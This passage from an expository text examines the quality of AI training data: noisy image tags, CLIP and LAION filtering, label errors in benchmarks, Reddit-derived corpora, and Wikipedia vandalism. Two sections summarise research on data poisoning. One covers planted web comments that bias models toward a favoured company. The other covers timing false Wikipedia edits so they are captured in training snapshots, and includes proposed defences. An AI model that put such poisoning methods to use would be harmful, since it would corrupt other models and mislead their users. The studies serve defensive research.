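The predictor can still rank photos correctly for a single tag. If one in 10,000 photos without sky has the tag, the predictor gives those photos 0.0001, so every photo with sky ranks above them. This depends on people leaving out the tag more or less at random. If they write "sky" mainly for sunsets, the predictor will rank sunsets first and gray skies well below them.

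### Training on raw Flickr tags

Izadinia and colleagues built missing tags into their model. Write z = 1 if a concept really applies to a picture, y = 1 if the uploader supplied the tag, and x for a list of numbers that describes the picture. The model is

P(z = 1 | x) = σ(w·x)

P(y = 1 | x) = π σ(w·x).

Here w is a list of learned weights, the function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and π is the probability that an uploader supplies a tag that applies. The researchers assumed that nobody adds a false tag. They also tried a version that allowed for false tags, but it did no better.

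Training repeats three steps for each tag:

1. For every untagged photo, the program estimates the probability that the concept applies anyway, α = (1 − π)σ / (1 − πσ). For tagged photos, α is 1.
2. It sets π to the share of the estimated true cases in which the uploader supplied the tag.
3. It adjusts the weights so that σ(w·x) moves closer to α.

With π = 0.05 and σ = 0.99, for example, α is about 0.989, so a photo that looks very much like sky but lacks the "sky" tag hardly counts as evidence against sky. Ordinary logistic regression would treat it as a photo without sky.

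The researchers trained on about 4.8 million photos and tested against the students' labels. They used the F-score, which combines the share of labels a program finds with the share it gets right. Ordinary regression on the Flickr tags scored 31.6, the robust version 32.3, and regression on hand-labeled pictures 36.0. They then used some of the hand labels to adjust one number per tag, which raises or lowers all of that tag's probabilities together. This brought the two Flickr models to 36.6 and 36.7. (The paper's text says these labels came from the training part of NUS-WIDE, but a table caption says the test part, which would flatter the result.)

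So the adjustment helped far more than the model of missing tags, which added 0.1 points once the adjustment was in place. The program's estimates of π also correlated only weakly with the rates measured from the students' labels (r = 0.34). It is hard to tell from tags alone whether a thing is rare but always tagged or common but seldom tagged.

The experiment also relied on hand labels, because the numbers describing each picture came from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that paid workers had sorted into categories.

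Joulin, van der Maaten and colleagues (2015) removed this dependence in *Learning Visual Features from Large Weakly Supervised Data*. They trained two image networks, the seven-layer AlexNet and the twelve-layer GoogLeNet, from scratch on 99.2 million Flickr photos, using the words in the titles, hashtags and captions as labels. They dropped the 500 most common words, such as "the", and trained the networks to predict the most frequent remaining words, starting with a list of 1,000.

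For each photo, the network computes a score s for every word on the list. With y = 1 for the words that accompany the photo and 0 for the others, the loss is

−Σ yₖ log [exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)], summed over the words k.

The probabilities assigned to the words must add up to 1, although several words can be true of a photo at once. The researchers picked a word at random, then a photo that had it, and treated every other word as wrong for that photo, including any others the uploader had written. This deliberately added more missing labels, but it kept the most common words from dominating, and they report that it worked well.

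They then tested whether the networks' internal features were useful for other tasks. For each task, they trained a simple classifier on these features using hand-labeled pictures, and they did the same with networks trained on ImageNet. The table gives average precision for Pascal VOC, a standard set of pictures of everyday objects, and accuracy for the rest, all in percent.

| Task | AlexNet, ImageNet | AlexNet, Flickr | GoogLeNet, ImageNet | GoogLeNet, Flickr |
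|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC objects | 59.8 | 62.4 | 77.1 | 73.2 |
| Indoor scenes | 53.8 | 53.2 | 64.0 | 55.6 |
| Human actions | 51.3 | 51.7 | 67.1 | 52.8 |
| Flower species | 80.3 | 69.7 | 79.1 | 65.8 |
| ImageNet categories | 53.6 | 34.9 | 69.9 | 33.6 |

With AlexNet, the Flickr features matched the ImageNet features on three of these five tasks. They did much worse on flowers, where the classifier has to tell similar species apart, and on ImageNet's own categories, where the network trained on ImageNet had an obvious advantage. With GoogLeNet, they did worse on every task. Joulin and colleagues suspected that GoogLeNet was too small to make full use of the Flickr data. Their claim that features from raw tags are as good as features from ImageNet therefore holds only for AlexNet, and only on three of the five tasks.

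### Why noisy tags were enough

Such poor labels still worked because a network has to detect sky to output 0.05 for photos with sky and almost nothing for the others. Its representation therefore separates the two kinds of photo, even though its output is a bad estimate of whether sky is there. A small amount of checked data can correct the output, as in the Flickr adjustment by Izadinia and colleagues.

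Wrong tags do less damage than one would expect from their number, partly because networks learn them later than correct ones. Yilmaz and Heckel (2019), in *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators*, searched Flickr tags for the names of 100 ImageNet categories and kept all 1.45 million pictures they found. Between 10 and 50 percent of the labels were correct, depending on the category. They trained a standard network on these pictures but stopped early, before it had memorized most of the wrong labels. It misclassified 10.56 percent of the test pictures, compared with 15 percent for the same network trained on ImageNet's 130,000 hand-checked pictures of the same categories.

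The comparison is between a large set with many wrong labels and a small clean one. If 10 to 50 percent of the Flickr labels are correct, the set contains between 145,000 and 725,000 correct labels, which is probably more than the number of pictures in the clean set.

A second experiment used tiny pictures in ten categories, and about half the labels were wrong. At the best stopping point, the network had fitted nearly all of the correct labels in a sample but only about 65 percent of all labels, which implies it had fitted roughly three in ten of the wrong ones.

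Yilmaz and Heckel also found that real labeling mistakes did less harm than labels they had switched at random. This looks inconsistent with the earlier point that random errors tend to cancel out, but many of the real mistakes were pictures that fit none of the categories. A screenshot labeled "dog" doesn't teach a network much about the difference between dogs and cats, whereas random switching labels pictures of cats "dog". The method failed for categories that overlap in meaning, where the mistakes are consistent and the wrong pictures resemble the right ones.

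### The contrastive loss

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns from whole captions instead of a fixed list of words. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners*, describe it as interpreting the text linked to an image as a ground-truth label, although nobody has checked most of that text. Its training loss, called InfoNCE, works as follows:

1. Take a batch of N pictures with their captions.
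2. An image encoder turns picture i into a list of numbers uᵢ, and a text encoder turns caption j into a list vⱼ of the same length. Both are scaled to length 1.
3. Compute the cosine similarity sᵢⱼ = uᵢ·vⱼ for every picture and every caption. It ranges from −1 to 1.
4. Turn the similarities for each picture into a probability for its own caption, pᵢ = exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ). The temperature τ is a small positive number that makes differences count for more.
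5. Do the same for each caption across all the pictures, which gives qᵢ.
6. Adjust both encoders to lower the loss L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ (log pᵢ + log qᵢ).

Suppose a batch has three pairs, and one picture's similarities to the three captions are 5, 2 and 1 after division by τ. If the picture's own caption scores 5, p is 0.94 and −log p is 0.07. If another caption scores 5 and its own scores 2, p is 0.05 and −log p is 3.07.

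The encoders only need enough information to pick the right caption from the batch. A random batch seldom includes another picture with the same animals the other way round, so they can usually match "a cat left of a dog" with its picture by recognizing a cat and a dog. The loss also treats every other caption in the batch as wrong, so a picture of a sunset counts as a mismatch for a different photographer's caption "sunset", just as a missing tag counts as a wrong one.

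How this loss compares with simpler methods depends on the captions. Feuer and colleagues tested it on unusual pictures, such as sketches, against an ordinary classifier that got its labels by searching the captions for category names. The classifier sometimes did better with captions from web pages, but it always did worse with Flickr text.

A multimodal language model typically reuses the image encoder but not the text encoder. This encoder divides a picture into patches and produces a list of numbers for each. A small connecting network converts these lists into the format the language model uses for tokens, and the language model processes them along with the user's question. Developers usually train the combined system further on pictures with descriptions, questions and answers.

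The faults of web captions can reach a chatbot even if its text corpus contains none of those captions. *CountVideoBench* (2026) argues that models that answer questions about videos inherit a weakness in counting from their encoders, which learned from captions that give almost no information about how many objects a picture shows. Later training can reduce this weakness, since several multimodal models count far better than the encoders alone.

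### Filtering by similarity score

Web captions are mostly alt-text, the text a page supplies in case a picture does not load. In *RedCaps*, Desai, Kaul and colleagues call it an "oft-overlooked fallback" that frequently contains metadata or generic phrases. In one widely used collection, the most frequent three-word phrases included "image may contain", which suggests programs wrote some of the captions.

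The usual remedy is to have a model score how well each picture matches its text. LAION, a German nonprofit, collected pictures and text from the web and used OpenAI's CLIP to compute the cosine similarity of each pair. For its set of 400 million pairs, it discarded those below 0.3, according to *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (Shirali and Hardt, 2024). For the later LAION-2B, the limit was 0.28. Other researchers then used these sets to train new models of the same kind, such as OpenCLIP.

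The filter removes a lot of irrelevant text, but it scores pairs using what CLIP has already learned. If CLIP doesn't recognize a tool, a correct caption that names it gets a low score, and the next model has fewer chances to learn the word. The filter also keeps poor captions that CLIP scores highly.

*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) documents an error of the second type. CLIP tends to give pictures that contain writing a high score, especially when the caption repeats the writing. A photo of a book cover captioned with its title easily passes LAION's CLIP filter, even though the caption describes only the lettering. LAION therefore has a high proportion of such pairs, and a model trained on them learns to match letters in the picture to letters in the caption.

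The same can happen to whole groups of pictures. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) audited CLIP filtering on DataComp's CommonPool, another large web collection. The filter was more likely to keep data related to Western countries. It also excluded some marginalized groups at higher rates, although they were already underrepresented before filtering. (Developers filter text with small models too, which a later section covers.)

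### Errors in hand-checked labels

All of these comparisons use hand-checked labels as the standard, but hand-checked labels also contain errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. A program flagged labels that differed from a trained model's predictions, and five paid workers reviewed each flagged example. A label counted as an error if fewer than three workers supported it. The workers confirmed about half of the flags.

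The average error rate was at least 3.3 percent, coincidentally the same as the estimate for contradictions in Wikipedia. In ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for testing, at least 2,916 of the 50,000 labels were wrong, or nearly 6 percent. Both figures are lower bounds because nobody checked the labels that the program had not flagged.

The 2,916 ImageNet errors are of several kinds. In 1,428 cases, most workers agreed on a different label. In another 597, the original label and the alternative were both right because the picture showed two things, so the original label was incomplete. In the rest, neither label fitted or the workers could not agree.

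Correcting the labels barely changed the ranking of models on the full test sets. On the mislabeled pictures alone, however, the models that best matched the original wrong labels did worst when scored against the corrected labels. Larger models reproduced the systematic errors more closely because they were better at predicting what the labelers would have written.

Nonexperts can't correct a mistake that they would make themselves. Luccioni and Rolnick, in *Bugs in the Data*, had 20 specialists check the 13,450 wild animal pictures in the same ImageNet validation set, and 12.3 percent were mislabeled. The error rate was 7 percent for birds and 27 percent for reptiles. In the category for the black-footed ferret, a rare nocturnal species, at most 2 of the 50 pictures were labeled correctly, and almost all the others showed domestic ferrets in people's homes. The photographers' descriptions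 were presumably loose, and the workers who checked the pictures did not know the difference between the two species.

This is a coherent error, and the method of Northcutt and colleagues might well miss it. A model trained on domestic ferrets labeled "black-footed ferret" would predict that label for them. Even if the method flagged a picture, the workers would compare it with examples the program had selected from the category, and these would probably show domestic ferrets too.

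Careful checking can also distort a collection without making any label wrong. Shirali and Hardt tried to recreate ImageNet from LAION by selecting pictures only by their captions, which gave them 822,000 pictures in 915 of the 1,000 categories. The new pictures were more varied, so models trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on them, although CLIP was about equally accurate on both sets.

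Shirali and Hardt's explanation is that ImageNet's workers saw each picture before accepting it and preferred typical examples, whereas a caption reveals little about how typical a picture looks. As evidence, they showed that among versions of a later ImageNet test set, those with pictures that workers had accepted less readily looked more like the LAION set. ImageNet's labels are more accurate than Flickr's tags, but its pictures are less representative of what people photograph.

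### What captions leave out

Researchers have long known that people label images selectively, and *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (2015) dealt with training image classifiers on such labels. Recent work examines how these omissions affect models trained on billions of captions. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) started from the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which people say as much as the situation requires and no more. Someone who posts a picture of a cat and a dog has no reason to write which is on the left or that there are no parrots. Kamath and colleagues therefore expected captions to rarely include spatial relations, numbers, negation and words about time, such as "before" and "after".

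They searched several collections for keywords and checked 100 hits of each type by hand, because a search for "right of" also finds "right of way". They also wrote multiple-choice tests for the four skills. The table compares OpenCLIP, which was trained only on LAION, with Molmo, a multimodal language model whose developers had people describe pictures aloud in detail. All figures are percentages.

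| Kind of language | Share of LAION-2B captions | Share of Molmo's training text | OpenCLIP (ViT-H/14) score | Molmo 7B-D score | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 0.1 | 2.2 | 26.0 | 87.6 | 25.0 |
| Counting | 1.7 | 16.8 | 60.0 | 83.8 | 11.1 |
| Negation | 0.1 | 3.2 | 13.2 | 41.3 | 25.0 |
| Time | 0.2 | 0.3 | 59.0 | 80.5 | 50.0 |

For comparison, the word "black" alone occurs in 3.2 percent of LAION captions. OpenCLIP performed close to chance on spatial relations and worse than chance on negation. In the negation test, the model had to choose the true caption from four, such as "a photo of a car that is not red". It tended to ignore "not" and choose a caption naming an attribute that the object did have.

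The table fits the explanation fairly well, except that Molmo did much better than OpenCLIP on questions about time, even though language about time was almost as rare in Molmo's training data. Molmo also includes a language model trained on a great deal of other text, so caption frequency can't be the only cause of the differences. The pictures in the counting test originally came from LAION, which favored OpenCLIP.

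### Larger models and better captions

Kamath and colleagues tested 32 OpenCLIP models that differed in size, amount of data and length of training. With more computation, the models got no better at handling spatial relations or time, and only slightly better at negation. Counting improved, but so slowly that reaching human accuracy would require several orders of magnitude more computation. Adding captions translated from other languages made most scores worse, so speakers of other languages seem to leave the same things out of their captions.

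These results apply to one family of models with one kind of training data. The closed models in the study date from 2024, and some had nearly solved the spatial test, which shows two household objects at a time. OpenAI's o1 scored 97.6 percent on that test and 64.7 percent on negation, while GPT-4o scored 22.2 percent on negation, worse than random guessing. The developers have not published their training data, so outsiders can't tell whether scale or better captions explains the difference. Newer models may do better on all four tests.

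People supply the missing information more often when the instructions ask for it. Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. Under the instructions from COCO, an older captioning project, 2 percent of the captions contained a true negation and 2 percent mentioned time. When the instructions asked for all four kinds of language, the shares rose to 52 and 44 percent. Asking for longer captions mostly produced more of what people already mentioned.

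How much a model gains from such captions is less clear. The researchers lacked the resources to collect them on a large scale, so they took counting questions from an existing collection and mixed them with ordinary training data until 39 percent of the examples involved counting. Further training on these 26,000 examples raised the counting score of LLaVA-1.5, an older multimodal model, from 49.8 to 54.4 percent, while the same amount of ordinary data raised it to 50.7. The improvement is real but small, and it doesn't show the effect of using better captions from the start of training.

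Using a model to write captions can reintroduce the errors. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA's training text under instructions to mention numbers and positions. Counting words appeared in 12.4 percent of that text, but only 6.0 percent contained a correct count of something visible, according to the hand check. Some descriptions used "left of" for an object on the right.

Most work on repairs concerns negation. *Know "No" Better* (2025) found that captions with negation are rare in the kind of data CLIP is trained on, and that they often don't match the picture. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) and *TNG-CLIP* (2025) both generate negated captions for training. *TNG-CLIP* makes new ones on every pass through the data to keep the wording varied.

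Such training raises scores on the tests its designers use, but later papers question how much the models have learned. *Not Just What's There* (2026) warns that the training can overwrite what CLIP had already learned and may transfer poorly to other kinds of pictures. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that, after training on artificial captions, some models collapsed and matched text with unrelated pictures. It also argues that the standard tests reward general similarity of meaning as well as any understanding of "not".

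*Bi-MCQ* (2026) argues that scarce data is only part of the problem, and that the way models compare pictures with text is also a cause. This is plausible for CLIP, which reduces a caption to one list of numbers and a picture to another. "A dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass" share nearly all their words, and the loss seldom requires the encoder to separate them. Models may need both better captions and a loss that makes use of them.

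Some counting errors in multimodal models come from correct prior knowledge. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five models on familiar subjects, such as animals and the three-striped Adidas logo. The models got every answer right on the original pictures, but on altered versions, which might show an extra leg or stripe, they counted correctly only 17 percent of the time on average. About three quarters of their answers on the altered versions were the ones prior knowledge would suggest. *CounterCount* (2026) objects that small edits and high counts in earlier tests make it hard to separate this effect from poor perception. But poor perception alone would not explain why so many of the wrong answers were the usual number.

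## What do discussion forums contribute, and how reliable is it?

Developers train models on discussion forum posts, use the links that forum users share to decide which other web pages to keep, and let search engines and chatbots look up posts when someone asks a question. If a developer uses only the links, the corpus may contain no forum posts, and its accuracy then depends on the pages that users chose to share.

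Most of the evidence comes from Reddit, a website divided into communities called subreddits, each with its own topic and moderators. Users post text or links, and other users comment and vote. The score of a post or comment, also called karma, is the number of votes for it minus the number against.

### Links as a guide to good pages

OpenAI's GPT-2, an early language model, learned from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, explain why. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, was more than large enough, but many of its pages were unintelligible, and paying people to sort through them would have cost too much. The researchers let Reddit's voters do the sorting instead. They built their corpus, WebText, as follows:

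1. Collect the links to other websites in Reddit posts up to December 2017.
2. Keep those that received a score of at least 3, which left 45 million links.
3. Extract the text of the linked pages.
4. Remove duplicates and all Wikipedia pages, and do some further cleaning.

OpenAI did not release WebText, so Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen built an open copy, the OpenWebTextCorpus. OpenWebText2 later extended the coverage to more years and all languages. *WebText Background*, in the OpenWebText2 documentation, describes Reddit as a source of "decentralized curation by design".

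| Corpus | Links up to | Minimum score | Documents | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebText | December 2017 | 3 | slightly over 8 million | 40 GB |
| OpenWebTextCorpus | December 2017 | 3 | 8.0 million | 40 GB |
| OpenWebText2 | April 2020 | 3 | 17.1 million | 65.86 GB |
| OpenWebText2, raw version | April 2020 | none | 69.5 million | 193.89 GB |

A score of 3 is easy to reach. Reddit gives each new post one point for its author's own vote, so a post needs just two more votes for it than against it. Radford and colleagues called the score only a heuristic indicator of whether other users found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny". Voters don't have to open the link, and some vote for a post because its title makes fun of the page.

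The rule probably does remove a lot of spam and gibberish, since few people vote for either. Its effect on accuracy is harder to predict. Suppose a share t of the linked pages is accurate. Accurate pages reach a score of 3 with probability a, and inaccurate ones with probability b. The accurate share of the pages that remain is then

ta / (ta + (1 − t)b).

If t is 0.9 and the votes have nothing to do with accuracy, so that a = b, the share stays at 90 percent. It rises to about 95 percent if inaccurate pages are half as likely to pass, and falls to about 82 percent if they are twice as likely, perhaps because they are funnier. Everything depends on the ratio of a to b, which Radford and colleagues did not measure. Someone could estimate it from the raw version of OpenWebText2, which keeps the Reddit data for each page, by checking a sample of pages on either side of the threshold. (A later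 section covers experiments on whether votes track truth.)

For some questions, other users' approval of an answer is close to what a reader wants to know. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) takes posts from a subreddit about self-discipline and uses the highest-scoring comment as an example of the best human advice, describing votes as a usable signal of "perceived quality". That seems reasonable for advice on how to stop putting off homework, but much less so for factual questions such as the year a watch came out.

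### How many links lead to unreliable sites

*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a study mainly about offensive output from language models, also examined the sources of WebText's pages. OpenAI had not published the addresses, so the researchers used the roughly 2.3 million documents they found that also appeared in the OpenWebTextCorpus. At least 272,000 of these came from news sites that an earlier project had rated low or mixed for factual reliability. The paper reports this as 12 percent of the shared documents that had a rating, but 272,000 is about 12 percent of all the shared documents, so the proportion among rated ones could be higher.

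At least 212,000 documents in the open copy, about 3 percent, came from links posted on subreddits that Reddit has banned or quarantined (restricted access to). At least 63,000 of the documents that the copy shares with WebText had also appeared on such subreddits, even though OpenAI used a blocklist of offensive communities. A minimum score is a weak defense against false stories in these communities, because the people voting there may well like them.

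In *Sub-Standards and Mal-Practices*, Hanley and Durumeric (2025) examined 327 million Reddit posts from January 2020 to June 2021. They found 633,585 links to 1,054 news sites that fact-checkers rate as unreliable, and 7,546,917 links to 3,754 news sites rated as mostly reliable or better. About 7.7 percent of the links to rated sites therefore went to unreliable ones, though links to unreliable sites amounted to only 0.2 percent of all posts.

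Like the count of Pravda links on Wikipedia, these figures describe websites, not the accuracy of individual articles. They also leave out sites with a middling rating and include links that bots seem to have posted. For example, the subreddit with the most links to reliable sites, more than a million, is r/AutoNewspaper, whose name suggests automated posting.

Ten subreddits account for 64 percent of the unreliable links, and one of them, r/TheNewsFeed, for 21 percent, according to Hanley and Durumeric's counts. A developer could remove most of these links by blocking those ten, but some would remain because the links appeared in 9,462 subreddits. For example, users of a subreddit about the video game Street Fighter posted 409 links to the anonymous message board 4chan.

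Links to unreliable sites also attracted fewer comments, about 8 each compared with 35 for links to reliable sites. They may have attracted fewer votes too, in which case a minimum score would remove more of them, but this is a guess because Hanley and Durumeric do not report scores.

### What a thread has that an article lacks

Forum posts contain first-hand accounts that an encyclopedia leaves out on purpose. The people who asked primary sources about the Casio watch could have posted the answer on a forum. Someone who has repaired a particular boiler or lived with a particular illness can describe it there, even if no newspaper has.

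A thread also preserves disagreement. Objections appear right below the claim, often with a reason or a link, whereas a Wikipedia article usually presents one version of an event, with the arguments about it on a separate talk page.

Forum users don't always accept the better answer. Message-board users dismissed the correction about Joe Streater, for example. Still, a corpus with the whole thread would contain the correction and evidence that people disagreed. Whether a model can learn from this depends on how the developer processes the thread.

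### From posts to quiz questions

Shi and colleagues describe this processing for FlexOlmo, an experimental model from the Allen Institute for AI, in unusual detail:

1. They started with an archive of Reddit from March 2023 and joined each post to the highest-scoring comment that replied to it directly.
2. They discarded deleted posts, posts marked as adult, and everything from a list of 26,123 banned or adult subreddits. They also dropped posts with pictures or video and posts by accounts that a public list identifies as likely bots.
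3. They removed duplicates.
4. They turned questions from the MMLU exam into search queries and retrieved the five closest posts for each. They kept a subreddit if it supplied at least 20 different posts for one category of the exam, or at least 100 hits overall. This left 151 subreddits.
5. GPT-4o mini rewrote the remaining posts and comments as multiple-choice questions in seven formats, such as filling in a blank or judging whether a statement is true.

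The finished set has 9.9 billion tokens. None of the steps checks statements against an outside source. Reddit usually bans communities for their conduct rather than for factual errors, and a post can closely resemble an exam question and still give the wrong answer.

The first step also removes most of the disagreement. If the highest-scoring comment is wrong and someone corrects it in a reply, the pipeline keeps the mistake and drops the correction.

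Rewriting could in principle catch errors, because GPT-4o mini might detect a false claim and leave it out. But the prompt doesn't include an instruction to do this. Its instructions are to convert the information in the text into academic questions and not to refer to the text. In a hypothetical case where a Reddit user writes, "I think it was 1991, but don't quote me on that," the model could follow these instructions and produce a question with 1991 as the answer, without the doubt or any sign that the date came from a stranger on Reddit.

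One of the sample questions in the prompt, about which of Paris, Athens and Chicago are cities in the US, has a wrong answer if read literally. The answer given is "Chicago only", but there is a Paris in Texas and an Athens in Georgia, and "all three" was among the options. The example was only meant to show the format, but it illustrates that a correctly formatted question can still have a wrong answer.

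To test the rewriting, Shi and colleagues continued training a model with seven billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on a mixture of half web pages and half Reddit text. The Reddit text was the filtered posts in one run and the rewritten questions in the other.

| Reddit text | Nine multiple-choice tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered posts | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Rewritten as questions | 0.76 | 0.66 |

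The rewriting clearly raised the scores. However, all of these tests are multiple-choice, and the researchers modeled their seven formats on MMLU, so the model may just have had more practice with that kind of question. GPT-4o mini may also have added correct information that wasn't in the posts. To find out whether the rewritten questions are more accurate than the posts, someone would have to check a sample of both against the facts.

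Another result suggests that practice explains part of the gain. When Shi and colleagues trained a copy of their public model on the Reddit set alone, its MMLU score hardly changed, from 55.9 to 56.1, but its average on five tests that require a written answer, including trivia questions, fell from 58.8 to 36.5. Copies trained only on news, computer code or other single sources also got worse on these tests, but by less. Narrow training, rather than false statements in Reddit posts, therefore seems to be the main cause of the drop.

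The later *Olmo 3* model uses the same method on a larger scale. Its developers generated 21.6 billion tokens of Reddit questions and used about a quarter of them in midtraining, and their main description of the data mentions no check of the answers. Forum writing also influences the choice of web pages for pretraining. The developers' quality classifier, a program that scores web pages, learned what good text looks like partly from ELI5, a collection of questions and answers from a subreddit where people ask for simple explanations. (The section on filtering returns to such classifiers.)

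### Planted comments

Research on propaganda gives more direct evidence of what rewriting removes. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied text planted in the public comment sections of websites to influence future models. When a model rewrote such text, most of the nonsense strings disappeared, but about two thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs survived. The claims in their training experiments favored one company over a competitor, for example Boeing over Airbus, and many were matters of opinion. Clearly false statements might survive less often, but the result gives little reason to expect rewriting to work as a fact check.

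Planted comments can also survive the earlier steps of crawling and filtering. Graf and colleagues estimate that a page drawn at random from Common Crawl has about a 0.13 percent chance of carrying planted text into the finished corpus. That chance is small, but Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 percent of the documents in the collection behind *Olmo 3*. The comparison makes the threat look somewhat larger than it is, because a page with one short planted comment counts the same as an entire encyclopedia article. The estimate also comes from a simulation, so it doesn't show that anyone has planted text in an existing corpus this way.

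The researchers then trained small models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, on text that included planted claims. The models came to prefer the favored company. Later training on instructions weakened the preference, and more so in the larger models. (A later section describes what happened when researchers trained models on misleading Facebook posts.)

### Glue on pizza

The best-known forum error reached users through Google's AI Overviews rather than through a model's training. The feature, introduced in the United States in May 2024, put an answer written by a language model above the ordinary search results. Users soon found strange answers, including one that suggested mixing about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese in place (Fortune, 2024). 9to5Google traced the advice to a joking Reddit comment from about ten years earlier.

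Google explained in *AI Overviews* that the feature draws on web searches as well as its training data, and that the model writes an answer the top results are supposed to support. Google acknowledged that some overviews had used "sarcastic or troll-y content from discussion forums", but also called forums a great source of authentic, first-hand information.

Google's account includes another example of how a search can return a joke. Before the mistakes attracted attention, practically nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat, and hardly any serious pages dealt with the question. One page that did was satire, which a geological software company had republished on its website. The search worked properly in that it found a page about eating rocks. There are probably few serious pages about gluing cheese to pizza either, since serious cooks have no reason to write about it.

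So the glue answer was mainly a failure of retrieval. The search found a joke, and the model restated it as advice. The model was partly at fault for not rejecting glue as an ingredient, but Google had designed the feature to follow the pages it found.

Google's explanation was in its own interest, since it made the error look like an unusual problem with searching. What happened next supports it, though. Android Authority reported that AI Overviews had recommended glue again, this time citing news articles about the first incident. Those articles were only weeks old, so the model is very unlikely to have learned from them in training. The joke may well be in training corpora too, along with many articles making fun of it, but this case can't show what a model would learn from them. (Common misconceptions that models repeat without searching are the subject of a later section.)

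Google said it had made more than a dozen technical improvements. The ones it described limit satire and humor, reduce the use of forum posts and other user-written pages where they could give misleading advice, and block overviews for some kinds of questions. None of these involved retraining the model.

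## Do edits, votes and notes remove false statements before training?

Google could deal with the glue answer by changing which pages its search engine used. A language model is trained on a copy of each source and keeps what it learned from that copy. A correction by readers or editors helps only if they make it before the developer copies the source and it changes the text that the developer takes.

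### How many false statements are standing at once

Suppose false statements arrive at a source at a steady rate of A per day, and each one stays for T days on average before someone removes it. Once arrivals and removals balance, the number standing at any moment is

N = A × T.

The average T can obscure large differences in how long false edits last. In a hypothetical encyclopedia that receives 1,000 false edits a day, editors might remove 95 percent of them after one hour, while the other 5 percent last 200 days.

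Short-lived: 950 × 1/24 ≈ 40

Long-lived: 50 × 200 = 10,000

A snapshot of this encyclopedia contains about 10,040 false statements, and all but 40 of them are long-lived. The editors fix 95 percent of false edits within an hour, but that rate is a poor guide to what a model reads. The next table, also with invented figures, shows how the numbers change if the editors improve.

| Change | Short-lived | Long-lived |
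|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 10,000 |
| Quick removals take 6 minutes instead of an hour | 4 | 10,000 |
| Editors catch 96 percent within the hour instead of 95 | 40 | 8,000 |
| The rest last 100 days instead of 200 | 40 | 5,000 |

Making the quick removals ten times faster hardly matters. Catching one more edit in a hundred removes 2,000 false statements.

### Patrols, bots and protected pages

Wikipedia's volunteers patrol a running list of recent edits and *revert* the bad ones, meaning they restore an earlier version of the page. Programs do some of this work. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) describes an early classifier that used the words in an edit to predict whether an unregistered user had vandalized the page. Its predictions could go to a bot that reverts edits automatically, or to software such as Huggle, which helps a person check the edits.

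Administrators can also protect a page, which restricts who may edit it. In the model above, patrols and bots shorten T, while protection lowers A. However, protection also prevents some people who notice a real mistake from correcting it.

These checks work best against edits that look wrong. Wikipedia's own examples of vandalism, quoted in *Group Minds and the Case of Wikipedia* (2014), are obscenities, crude humor, blanked pages and obvious nonsense. A program that looks at words can spot an obscenity, but the wording alone would not reveal that a watch came out in 1989 rather than 1991, or that Joe Streater's name did not belong beside those of his former teammates.

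In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how quickly editors reverted edits to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022. They identified reverts by the typical wording of their comments and assumed that each one removed the edit just before it. Half of the reverts came within about five minutes and 90 percent within a day, though about 32 percent took more than an hour. The paper also gives an average of 2.5 hours, which is about as low as the other figures allow, because the slowest tenth, which took over a day each, would alone add at least 2.4 hours. A few edits that stood for months would make the average much higher.

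These times cover only edits that somebody reverted. A falsehood has no reversal time if it is still on the page or if an editor fixed it in passing while rewriting a paragraph. When a revert undoes several edits at once, the method counts from the latest, which understates how long the earlier ones lasted. Reversal times are therefore worst at measuring long-lived falsehoods, like the 5 percent that supplied nearly all of the standing falsehoods in the invented example. Streater's name stayed for more than six years. If one false edit a day lasted that long, more than 2,000 would be standing at any time.

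A reverted edit was not necessarily false. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) counted 12,666 article edits by newcomers that were reverted within 48 hours. The newcomers reverted 1,375 of these themselves, mostly to undo small slips or test edits. *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?* (2019) found that editors had reverted 30.3 percent of article edits by unregistered users between 2008 and 2013, and 5.5 percent of those by registered users. The rate was 41.1 percent for people using Tor, a network that hides a user's address. Wikipedia's policy is to block Tor, so editors may have reverted some good edits only because they were made through it.

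### When the snapshot falls

Wikipedia regularly publishes complete snapshots of itself, and developers train on these. An edit that is live when the page is copied stays in that snapshot, even if a patroller reverts it five minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated, conservatively by their account, that someone could have gotten false edits into a snapshot for at least 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia's articles, if measures such as bans and rate limits had not stopped them.

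They proposed that Wikipedia copy its articles in random order, or delay each snapshot and apply the reverts that trusted editors make in the meantime. By their figures, waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50 to 90 percent.

Waiting looks like a good defense against vandalism, but it is much less effective against old errors. In the invented encyclopedia, a one-day wait removes the 40 short-lived falsehoods and the 50 long-lived ones that editors find that day, but leaves 9,950 long-lived ones. To reduce those, editors have to find errors sooner, perhaps with a search tool such as CLAIRE.

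### What one early vote does

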